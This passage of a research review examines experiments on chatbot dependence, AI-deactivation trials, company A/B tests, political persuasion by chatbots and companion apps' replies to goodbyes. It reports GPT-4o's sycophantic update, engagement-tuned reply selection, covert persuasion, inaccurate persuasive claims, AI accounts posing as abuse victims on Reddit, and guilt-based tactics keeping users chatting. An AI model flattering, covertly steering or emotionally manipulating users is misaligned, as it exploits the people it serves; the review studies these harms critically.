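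The trial also could not show whether anyone had trouble stopping, because participants were paid to return each day and then lost access. The researchers could have kept the chatbot available for another month without paying participants, as the UBC team did for a week with its student chat rooms. If people with the dependency profile had kept coming back more than others who enjoyed the chatbot equally, there would be much stronger evidence that the profile reflects dependency.

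## Trials that take the chatbot away, and experiments run by companies

Most of the trials described so far gave people a chatbot they had not chosen. In a withdrawal trial, researchers instead study people who already use a chatbot habitually and randomly assign some of them to stop. Participants keep their own jobs, friends and routines. Companies withdraw or restrict companions fairly often, as the examples in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) show, but when a change affects everyone at once, there is no randomised comparison group.

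### The Facebook experiment

These trials follow a design used in social media research. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being.

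After the four weeks, people who had deactivated Facebook kept using it less and put a lower money value on it than before. Some had apparently overestimated how much they would miss it, which they could learn only by going without it. A survey of Facebook users would have recorded that overestimate as the value of the product.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used this design with 625 American ChatGPT users. Participants had used ChatGPT for at least a month, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it, and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. They chose a one-day comparison group, rather than one that carried on as usual, to reduce demand effects and uneven dropout.

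The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | +0.13 | 0.08 (not significant) |
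| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 | 0.58 (not significant) |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.02 |

The effect on loneliness was half the size of what is conventionally called a small effect. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly. The average increase in time spent socialising was not significant either, although the abstract lists it among the significant increases. The gap in socialising time between the groups widened from day to day, and that trend was significant.

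Productivity was the most frequent purpose of AI use for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges between people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. In the two-week group, 7.7% of written answers described turning to people for something the participant would have asked AI. A further 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, while 42.3% reported little or no change in the participant's social life.

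People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer gained more from stopping, but the heaviest users did not. If time with AI simply replaced time with people, the heaviest users should have gained most. The researchers propose that long-standing users may have lost more of the habit of asking other people. Early adopters may instead differ in some other way, since nobody randomly assigned how long people had used ChatGPT.

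The trial therefore gives some evidence that a chatbot can affect loneliness without any emotional bond, but little evidence about AI companions. A widower who loses his nightly conversations with one might ring his daughter more often, or he might be lonelier. Researchers would need to run a similar trial among people who use a chatbot for company to find out.

### Compliance, dropout and multiple outcomes

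A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from a phone. Of the people who finished the trial, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. The automatic check would have missed anyone who used an assistant other than ChatGPT on a phone. People in the two-week group also had a reason not to admit such use, because they earned an $80 bonus for complying. Undetected use would normally make the measured effect too small.

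Dropout is a bigger concern. The last survey of the trial period is missing for 14.1% of the two-week group and 25.7% of the one-day group, who stood to earn a bonus of only $5.71. Zhao and colleagues assumed that dropouts would have resembled finishers with similar recorded answers. A rough calculation shows how wrong that assumption would have to be to explain the result:

true difference = −0.10 + 0.141 × d₁₄ − 0.257 × d₁

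Here d₁₄ and d₁ are the extra change in loneliness among each group's dropouts, compared with that group's finishers. If the two are equal, both would have to be −0.86 for the true difference to be zero, which is hard to believe. But people may have left the groups for different reasons. The true difference would also be zero if those who left the two-week group had become lonelier by 0.7 standard deviations because they missed ChatGPT, while the other group's dropouts changed as much as its finishers. That is still a large change, but it is easier to believe.

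Testing more outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. For most outcomes, the researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank, counting from the smallest. They left loneliness and mood unadjusted because they had pre-registered each as a separate hypothesis. This is legitimate, but adjusting the two together would raise the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.028 × 2 / 1 = 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The main analysis also used every survey, while the pre-registered analysis used only the first and last. An analysis closer to the original plan gave estimates of similar size and direction.

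The team had planned for an effect of at least 0.3. Given the trial's precision, an estimate had to exceed about 0.09 to be significant, so a true effect smaller than that could have reached significance only if chance inflated the estimate. A repeat of the trial may well find an effect below 0.10.

All participants knew how long they had to abstain, so demand effects remain possible. Those who went two weeks without AI may have felt they ought to report a richer social life. A general wish to please the researchers would probably have raised their mood ratings too, and those ratings did not rise. But many people already believe that technology crowds out friends, and that belief could influence answers about loneliness and social contact in particular.

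The follow-up results, collected two weeks after the trial, also call for caution. The two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the one-day group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ clearly in messages or time. The two-week group may have cut back on other assistants, which the records do not cover, or reported the restraint they thought they should show. The loneliness effect rose from 0.10 to 0.16, but this is weak evidence that the benefit grew, because the 95% intervals (roughly 0.01 to 0.19 and 0.03 to 0.30) overlap heavily and only 442 people answered the follow-up.

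### Distress, recovery and price

A withdrawal trial can record how upset people are when they lose access to the chatbot, how they fare over the following weeks, and how much money they would want for giving it up. Each is a sign of dependence, but a person can show one without the others.

Losing access can cause severe distress at first. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable. The discomfort can also be mostly practical. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. Participants were frustrated, put off tasks and disliked having to ask other people for help, although some found that help better than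 the chatbot's. One compared the experience to living without a dishwasher. The study had no comparison group and deliberately excluded relationships with the chatbot.

Researchers can track recovery to learn whether the distress was a passing reaction to a broken routine. Two people may be equally miserable on the first evening without their companion, but by the tenth day one has started calling a friend while the other still cannot sleep. Only repeated measurements distinguish them, and a two-week average can hide a very bad first two days. Researchers also need to measure use after access returns, because someone who feels fine without the chatbot may still resume heavy use within an hour.

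People who put a price on giving up AI have to predict what losing it would be like. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users of AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a hypothetical payment. Each person saw one randomly chosen amount between $1 and $500 and accepted or refused it. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate an average price of $124.50 and a median of about $11. The average is much higher because a minority valued the tools very highly, and 12% of respondents turned down even $500. Nguyen's update covering July 2026, *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that individual valuations had fallen slightly since March.

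The two-week trial's payment of $40 a week comes to about $174 a month, and these estimates imply that roughly a fifth to a quarter of AI users would refuse that amount. The share is probably higher among people like those in the trial, because frequent users asked for more than others. The most dependent users are likely to be among those who refuse, so the trial probably left them out.

A high price can reflect usefulness, as with the translator mentioned earlier, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found higher valuations among people who used AI at work. Hypothetical answers also have no consequences for the people giving them. Researchers can add real consequences by asking each person for the lowest payment they would accept to give up the chatbot, then drawing a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the person's minimum, they receive the drawn price and lose access.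 Otherwise they keep the chatbot and get no payment.

Under these rules, participants do best by stating their true minimum. Suppose Mina's is $60. If she claims $100 and the draw is $80, she misses a deal worth $20 to her. If she claims $40 and the draw is $50, she has to give up the chatbot for $10 less than it is worth to her. None of the studies above used such a method to price a companion. Asking twice, before and after a period without the companion, would be most informative, because the Facebook experiment found that valuations fell after people had tried going without.

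### A/B tests at Chai Research

Companies routinely run randomised trials, called A/B tests, on their own users. They randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare what they do. Users behave as they normally would and usually don't know they are in a test, so demand effects hardly arise. The samples are also large. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin of error for a typical outcome is about 0.03 standard deviations, a third of the margin for loneliness in the two-week trial.

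Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, is one of the few companies to publish these tests. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a second, smaller model to score possible replies by how likely they were to keep the user engaged. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app displayed the highest-scoring one. For 30 days, new users received the chatbot either with or without this scoring.

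The team tried scoring models that predicted different signs of engagement. The table shows the change each produced compared with no scoring.

| What the model predicted | Length of conversations | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a replacement reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

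These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase raises that to about 13%. The version that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. Two measures of engagement can therefore rank the same designs differently, and a company that tracked only one could misjudge how engaging a design is.

The tests are good evidence that small changes in how a chatbot selects its replies affect how long people talk and whether they return. Irvine and colleagues assume that people do so because they find the conversation captivating. But someone may also return because they feel worse without the chatbot, and nobody measured loneliness, emotional dependence or time with friends. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper on tests on the Chai platform, acknowledges that retention may not match what the researchers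 care about. It adds a measure of average time spent per visiting user, which has the same ambiguity.

A company could easily add a short questionnaire, but it would also need to send it to people who had stopped using the app. Suppose lonely people are more likely to keep using version B than version A, but neither version changes anyone's loneliness. A survey of only the remaining users would find more loneliness with B, wrongly making it look as if the design caused it. Surveying everyone assigned to each version avoids this error, as long as enough of the people who left respond.

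### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A test can be accurate about what it measures and still support a bad decision, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

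OpenAI had tested the update on a small share of users before release, with favourable results. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and usage patterns. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at the release stage and went ahead because users seemed to like the model. It later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

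Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, investigated the company's response to users who had become destabilised. According to The Decoder's summary of their reporting, a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because people returned to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but management approved it.

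The update also trained the model on a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the influence of the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing the model partly with the same kind of rating was unlikely to expose the fault, because a model trained to earn approval tends to get good ratings.

Short tests are especially risky for designs whose appeal fades. An A/B test lasting a few days would have favoured the relationship-seeking versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial and missed the attachment that grew as the versions' appeal faded. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions change over time. OpenAI's account includes no measurement of dependence, so it is unknown whether the April update made anyone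 more dependent.

### Break reminders and encouragement designs

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced messages that suggest a break during long ChatGPT sessions. 9to5Mac (2025) reports that the company judges success by return visits rather than session length, so shorter sessions need not count against the product. Users who take a break may return soon afterward, and no published trial appears to have tested whether the reminders reduce total use, loneliness or dependence.

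Reminders could do more than shorten sessions, because a company could use them to find out what heavy use does to people. Researchers call this an encouragement design. They can't ethically or practically force a random half of users to cut down, but they can randomly decide who receives a nudge to do so. The calculation is the instrumental variable analysis mentioned in connection with the ChatGPT voices:

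effect of cutting down = effect of the nudge on the outcome / effect of the nudge on use

Suppose a company offers a random half of 200,000 users a setting that closes the chatbot at midnight. Of those offered the setting, 25% stop their late-night use, compared with 15% of the others. A month later, loneliness on a 100-point scale averages 39.8 in the group offered the setting and 40.0 in the other group. The estimated effect of stopping on loneliness is (39.8 − 40.0) / (0.25 − 0.15) = −2 points.

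The offer changes the behaviour of only 10% of people. Another 15% would have stopped anyway, and 75% carry on regardless. If the offer doesn't affect those two groups, the whole average drop of 0.2 points comes from the 10%, so dividing 0.2 by 0.10 gives their average drop of 2 points.

The same correction applies when people in a withdrawal trial break the rules. If 81% of the two-week group in Zhao and colleagues' trial gave up AI completely and nobody in the other group did so for two weeks, the effect of full abstention would be −0.10 / 0.81, or about −0.12. This estimate is slightly too large if people who used AI once still gained from abstaining on the other days.

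An encouragement design needs a nudge that clearly changes use, because the estimate divides by that change, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. With a standard deviation of 20 points and 100,000 people in each group, the margin of error in the example is about ±0.18 for the average difference and ±1.8 for the effect of stopping. With 10,000 in each group, the margin for the effect of stopping would be ±5.5, too wide to tell whether stopping helped or harmed people. Few universities could recruit enough people for such a trial, but a large chatbot company already has enough users.

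The nudge must also affect the outcome only by changing how much people use the chatbot. A message suggesting that they have chatted for long enough might make them feel judged, or prompt them to ring a friend without using the chatbot any less. If the message alone lowered everyone's loneliness by 0.1 points, the true effect of stopping in the example would be −1, half the estimate. Researchers could check for this by sending a third group a message about friendship that does not mention cutting down.

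The formula also assumes that the nudge doesn't make anyone use the chatbot more. Some people may do so out of defiance, or because a notification reminds them of it. Even if every assumption holds, the result describes only the people whom the nudge persuaded. Someone who has already tried and failed to stop will probably dismiss a polite reminder, so the estimate is least informative about the most dependent users.

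## Experiments on whether chatbots change opinions

In a typical experiment on chatbot persuasion, a paid volunteer talks once, for about ten minutes, to an unfamiliar chatbot that argues about politics. Most of these experiments do not involve companions. They leave little doubt that a chatbot can change people's opinions, but they provide much less evidence about whether people are easier to persuade once they have become attached to a chatbot.

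### The standard persuasion trial

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three such experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. Most were then randomly assigned a chatbot that argued for a set position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again, and some did so once more a month later. The basic calculation is simple:

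effect = average final attitude after persuasion − average final attitude in the control group

Researchers usually adjust for each person's starting attitude too, which makes the estimate more precise.

The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. This is how far opinions moved on the 100-point scale, not the share of people who changed sides. The two can differ a lot. In one part of the trial in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot openly argued against people's views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, which is 12% of the distance from one end to the other. But when the researchers treated one of the questions as a yes-or-no vote, the result shifted by 21 percentage points, because many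 people were close to the dividing line.

The choice of control conversation also affects the result. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group chatted with a chatbot about travel. Half of the study's topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, so merely talking to a chatbot, even about travel, might have changed someone's opinion. Other researchers compare two chatbots that argue for opposite sides, which gives a larger figure. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) did this before the 2024 US presidential election. People whose chatbot supported Kamala Harris became 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her. The difference between them and people whose chatbot supported Donald Trump was 3.1 points, because the Trump chatbot's group had moved slightly away from her.

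### Conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known early result. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed a neutral topic. Belief in the theory fell on average by about 20% of its starting level, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the reduction had not faded two months later.

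Later trials support the finding. Velez and colleagues cite nine experiments that reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. The effect therefore does not seem to depend on people thinking the source is an impartial machine, and it does not require an emotional bond.

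### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 language models on 707 political issues. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. They randomly assigned the chatbot one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

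Strategies that produced more factual claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The link is plausible, but the correlation is imprecisely estimated (0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99), and prompts that add facts may also change other features of a reply.

In the most persuasive conditions, where the effect averaged 15.9 points, about 30% of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have helped, since one model was no more persuasive when explicitly told to invent information.

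Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. This is somewhat reassuring about companions, which often know a lot about their users. But the information came from a questionnaire rather than from months of confiding in the chatbot.

If facts matter most in persuasion, chatbots have an advantage because they can recall and type them faster than people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive, although debaters limited to text cannot use their voice or presence.

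Lin and colleagues also found, in at least one of their election experiments, that a chatbot was more persuasive when it could use facts and evidence. In Canada in 2025, a chatbot that supported the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre made people 9.8 points more likely to say they would vote for him, compared with people whose chatbot supported his rival, Mark Carney. This difference was 6.9 points smaller when the chatbot avoided facts and evidence. Chatbots that supported Carney had an effect of 8.4 points, and those that supported the two leading candidates in Poland had effects of 9.5 and 6.3 points. The researchers measured stated intentions and did not check how participants voted.

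### How long the change lasts

To measure persistence, researchers divide the effect at a follow-up by the effect right after the conversation. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues (included in the table), a chatbot either praised social media or gave a balanced view. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% of it persisted.

| Trial | Topic | Time until follow-up | Share of first effect left |
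|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British political issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Election candidates | More than a month | About a third |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | Nearly all |

Some of the change outlasts the conversation, so participants probably weren't only being polite to the researchers. The differences between rows are harder to interpret because the topics and delays vary. Conspiracy beliefs may have stayed lower because the chatbot answered each person's own evidence, whereas voters kept hearing from both sides during a campaign.

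Results from small follow-ups can be misleading. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgments after two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up. The result narrowly met the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers.

### From opinions to actions

A person may agree with a cause and still do nothing about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could get people to act, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The chatbot encouraged people to sign, while the control group discussed something non-political. A signature counted only if the participant visited a separate website, entered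 their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

The persuasive conversations increased the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points, or roughly one person in five, in the second. People also gave about £0.08 more of a bonus payment, on average, to the organisation behind the petition.

In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for the petition but the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points). Combining all the strategies, including emotional appeals and helping people plan when to act, increased signatures the most (23.7 points). Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from those who had.

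Lin and colleagues found a similar division in the United States. Trump supporters and Harris supporters both became more likely to say they would vote after talking to a chatbot that favored their own candidate. A companion might therefore influence what its users do without changing their opinions, and a study that measured only attitudes would not detect this effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues report no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation. With so few versions, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible.

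### Strangers, announced topics and paid attention

Participants in these trials are paid, which keeps them reading arguments they might otherwise skip, so the trials probably overstate how much persuasion would occur in daily life. However, participants may be harder to persuade than a companion's user, because they have no reason to trust a chatbot they have just started using and they see its arguments only once.

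Many participants also know that the AI will try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes of Lin and colleagues' experiments. This knowledge can put people on their guard. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a general warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is biased. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year may not be on guard.

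Velez and colleagues changed several of these conditions at once. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against their view of basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The other participants used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had the open argument described earlier.

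The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. One reason is that basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the group never saw the subject mentioned.

Lack of exposure does not explain the whole difference. Assignment to the persuasive version raised the share of people who received at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing by that share, as in the encouragement designs described earlier, gives the effect on people who received an argument because of their assignment:

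0.034 / 0.51 = about 0.07 standard deviations

This is only a fifth of 0.36. A passing remark persuades people much less than a sustained argument, even from a familiar assistant. The quiet arguments had a median of 54 words per conversation about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

People who used the persuasive version were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that made its assistant argue more often or more forcefully would risk losing customers.

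The trial is the best available evidence that laboratory results overstate how much chatbots change political opinions in everyday use, but it is weaker evidence about companions. The participants used the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts, and nobody measured whether they had grown fond of it. People also talk to companions mostly about their own lives, which creates many more openings for advice than for arguments about economic policy.

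### Realism without consent

Velez and colleagues' participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more careful. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided this problem by not telling people about their experiment. Between late 2024 and early 2025, they used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, so the forum has a built-in measure of persuasion.

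Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a language model first guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. After they made it public in April 2025, members protested and Reddit threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish.

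According to a draft summary, the AI comments succeeded three to six times as often as human comments. Readers were not paid to pay attention and did not know they were in an experiment, so in those respects it was more realistic than any trial above. But the human comments were ordinary posts, not a randomly assigned comparison group, and people who ask to have their views challenged are unusually open to persuasion. The experiment therefore did not produce a reliable estimate of the AI's persuasiveness, despite deceiving its readers.

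The same approach would be harder to justify with companions, whose users may be grieving or have nobody else to talk to. The Reddit users had at least invited strangers to argue with them. A more acceptable compromise is to tell participants at the start that the chatbot may argue for certain positions during the study, without saying which ones or when. Researchers can then choose topics where a changed opinion does little harm, and explain everything at the end. All participants will have agreed to take part, though the warning will make some of them more wary.

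### Whether attachment adds to persuasion

Kirk and colleagues collected data that could help answer this question. In the political half of their month-long trial, people rated their support for the chatbot's position from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. Participants also had weekly conversations about moral dilemmas and about donating part of a £5 bonus to charity. The trial randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, so the team can compare how persuasive each version was. Their paper on attachment and well-being omits those comparisons, which they reserve for a separate manuscript.

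The relationship-seeking versions raised "reliance" by 2.7 points out of 100 compared with the relationship-avoiding ones. This score covers both wishing to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and having used its information or acted on its advice. The increase hints at greater influence, but people may have asked for more advice without finding it more convincing.

Even the results on issue support would need careful interpretation, because the steering changed the chatbot's arguments as well as the relationship. A warmer version may have flattered people more or given them fewer facts. If it was already more persuasive in the first session, attachment is very unlikely to be the reason. If the gap in persuasiveness between the versions widened from week to week, that would be better evidence that the growing bond mattered.

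Warm language alone does not seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 British participants read experts' advice about the budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talked to an assistant that argued against the advice. The study randomized whether the assistant was warm or neutral, and whether it related its explanations to the person's work or hobbies. The neutral assistant without tailored explanations reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth or tailoring alone made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, while adding both left it roughly as persuasive as adding neither.

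That pattern may not hold up, because the estimated combined effect was 0.20 in standardised units and the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.24 or more. The warmth consisted of greetings, praise and emojis in a single session, which is very different from attachment. Participants' budget decisions did not differ detectably between the versions.

Memory has had little effect either. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions had access to earlier conversations or to the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and one had neither. Over the five days, people felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to follow its advice, but closeness grew at about the same rate with every version.

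After the first session, people were less willing to follow advice from the personalised versions. The version with memory had nothing to remember at that point, so its instructions to personalise replies were probably responsible. Closeness and willingness to follow advice both rose over the five days. One may have caused the other, or people may have found the chatbot more useful with practice. The trial cannot show which explanation is correct.

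Velez and colleagues found that the quiet persuasion had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 on those who had not. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and people who trust an assistant may be easier to persuade in general.

### A trial that could answer the question

A direct test would randomly assign both the relationship and the persuasion. Half the participants would use a warm companion for several weeks, and the other half would use a neutral one. Within each half, some people would then hear arguments about an issue while the rest had an unrelated conversation. The table shows invented figures for support for a policy at the end, on a 100-point scale.

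| Earlier weeks | Unrelated conversation | Persuasive conversation | Effect of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Warm chatbot | 51 | 60 | 9 |

The number of interest is the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = (60 − 51) − (56 − 50) = 3

Without the groups that had an unrelated conversation, researchers would compare only 60 with 56 and conclude that warmth added 4 points to the chatbot's persuasive effect. One of those points is not due to persuasion, because people who used the warm chatbot ended up slightly more favourable to the policy even when their conversation was unrelated to it.

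The persuasive conversation should contain the same facts in the same tone for everyone, so that only the earlier weeks differ. Researchers should measure attitudes before those weeks, straight after the conversation and a month later, and give participants the chance to take a real action, such as signing a petition. Researchers should also measure attachment before the persuasion begins, to check that the warm chatbot produced more of it.

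Interactions require large samples. Suppose N people are divided equally among the four groups, and attitudes have a standard deviation of σ. The overall effect of persuasion compares one half of the sample with the other. The interaction combines four averages, each based on only a quarter of the sample. The standard errors are:

overall effect: √(σ² / (N/2) + σ² / (N/2)) = 2σ / √N

interaction: √(4 × σ² / (N/4)) = 4σ / √N

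The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. A trial needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 3,140 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction of that size.

The interaction will probably be smaller than the overall effect. The two would be equal only if persuasion worked three times as well after warm use, for example 9 points compared with 3. In the table, the overall effect is 7.5 points and the interaction is 3, so detecting the interaction takes 4 × (7.5 / 3)² = 25 times as many people as detecting the overall effect.

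With a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment would need about 8,700 participants. Adjusting for earlier attitudes can reduce this number considerably. The standard errors in Velez and colleagues' trial imply that their adjustments roughly halved the unexplained standard deviation, which would lower the number to about 2,200. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial was close to that size, so the experiment is feasible.

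A harder problem is that a few weeks of warmth may create little extra attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, separation distress differed by only about 6 points between the seeking and avoiding versions. Suppose every 10 points of distress made a chatbot's arguments 1 point more persuasive. The interaction in the trial would then be 0.6 points, far too small to detect with 2,200 people, even though a user with 50 points more distress would shift 5 points further.

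Researchers could recruit people who already have an AI companion and randomly assign some to hear arguments from that companion and others to hear the same arguments from an unfamiliar chatbot. If the companion proved more persuasive, its knowledge of the person might be the reason. To test this, a third group could hear the arguments from an unfamiliar chatbot with access to the person's conversations with the companion.

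## Experiments on whether companions steer what users do

A companion can influence people without arguing for anything. It might keep someone talking longer, bring them back the next day, sell them a subscription, or take the place of a call to a friend. Researchers have directly measured how long people stay in a conversation, but they have mostly relied on asking people whether they intend to return or to choose AI over other people. None of the experiments below recorded spending.

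### Replies to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a companion before closing the app, which gives the chatbot a last chance to prolong the conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) audited how six apps respond to these goodbyes. They ran 200 short conversations on each app, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" after four exchanges, and checked whether each reply used any of six tactics to keep the user from leaving.

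Five of the apps used at least one tactic in an average of 37.4% of replies, from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, never used one, and including it would lower the average to 31%. The average gives each app equal weight, so it doesn't measure the share of real goodbyes that receive such a reply.

To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 adults talk to a companion named Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The team randomly assigned each person either a neutral reply from Jessie or one that used one of five tactics from the audit. People could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes. They received a small bonus for staying longer, but did not know this in advance.

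| Reply to the goodbye | Share of replies in the audit (five apps) | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tactic | 62.6% | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 5.8% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Describes holding the user back | 5.0% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Presses the user to answer | 7.4% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 12.8% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
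| Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 7.9% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 1.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five tactics clearly kept people in the chat longer. They raised engagement by "up to 14x", according to the abstract, but that ratio is large because people who got the neutral reply sent almost no further messages. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about 82 seconds and three or four messages.

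The experiment is weaker evidence that people stayed against their wishes, because the researchers had told them to say goodbye and some may have been happy to go on talking. The neutral reply also closed the conversation by wishing the person a peaceful day, while the most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", invited an answer. Comparing the most effective reply with a friendly question about the person's evening would show how much of its effect came from hinting at something more to say and how much from leaving the conversation open.

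### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

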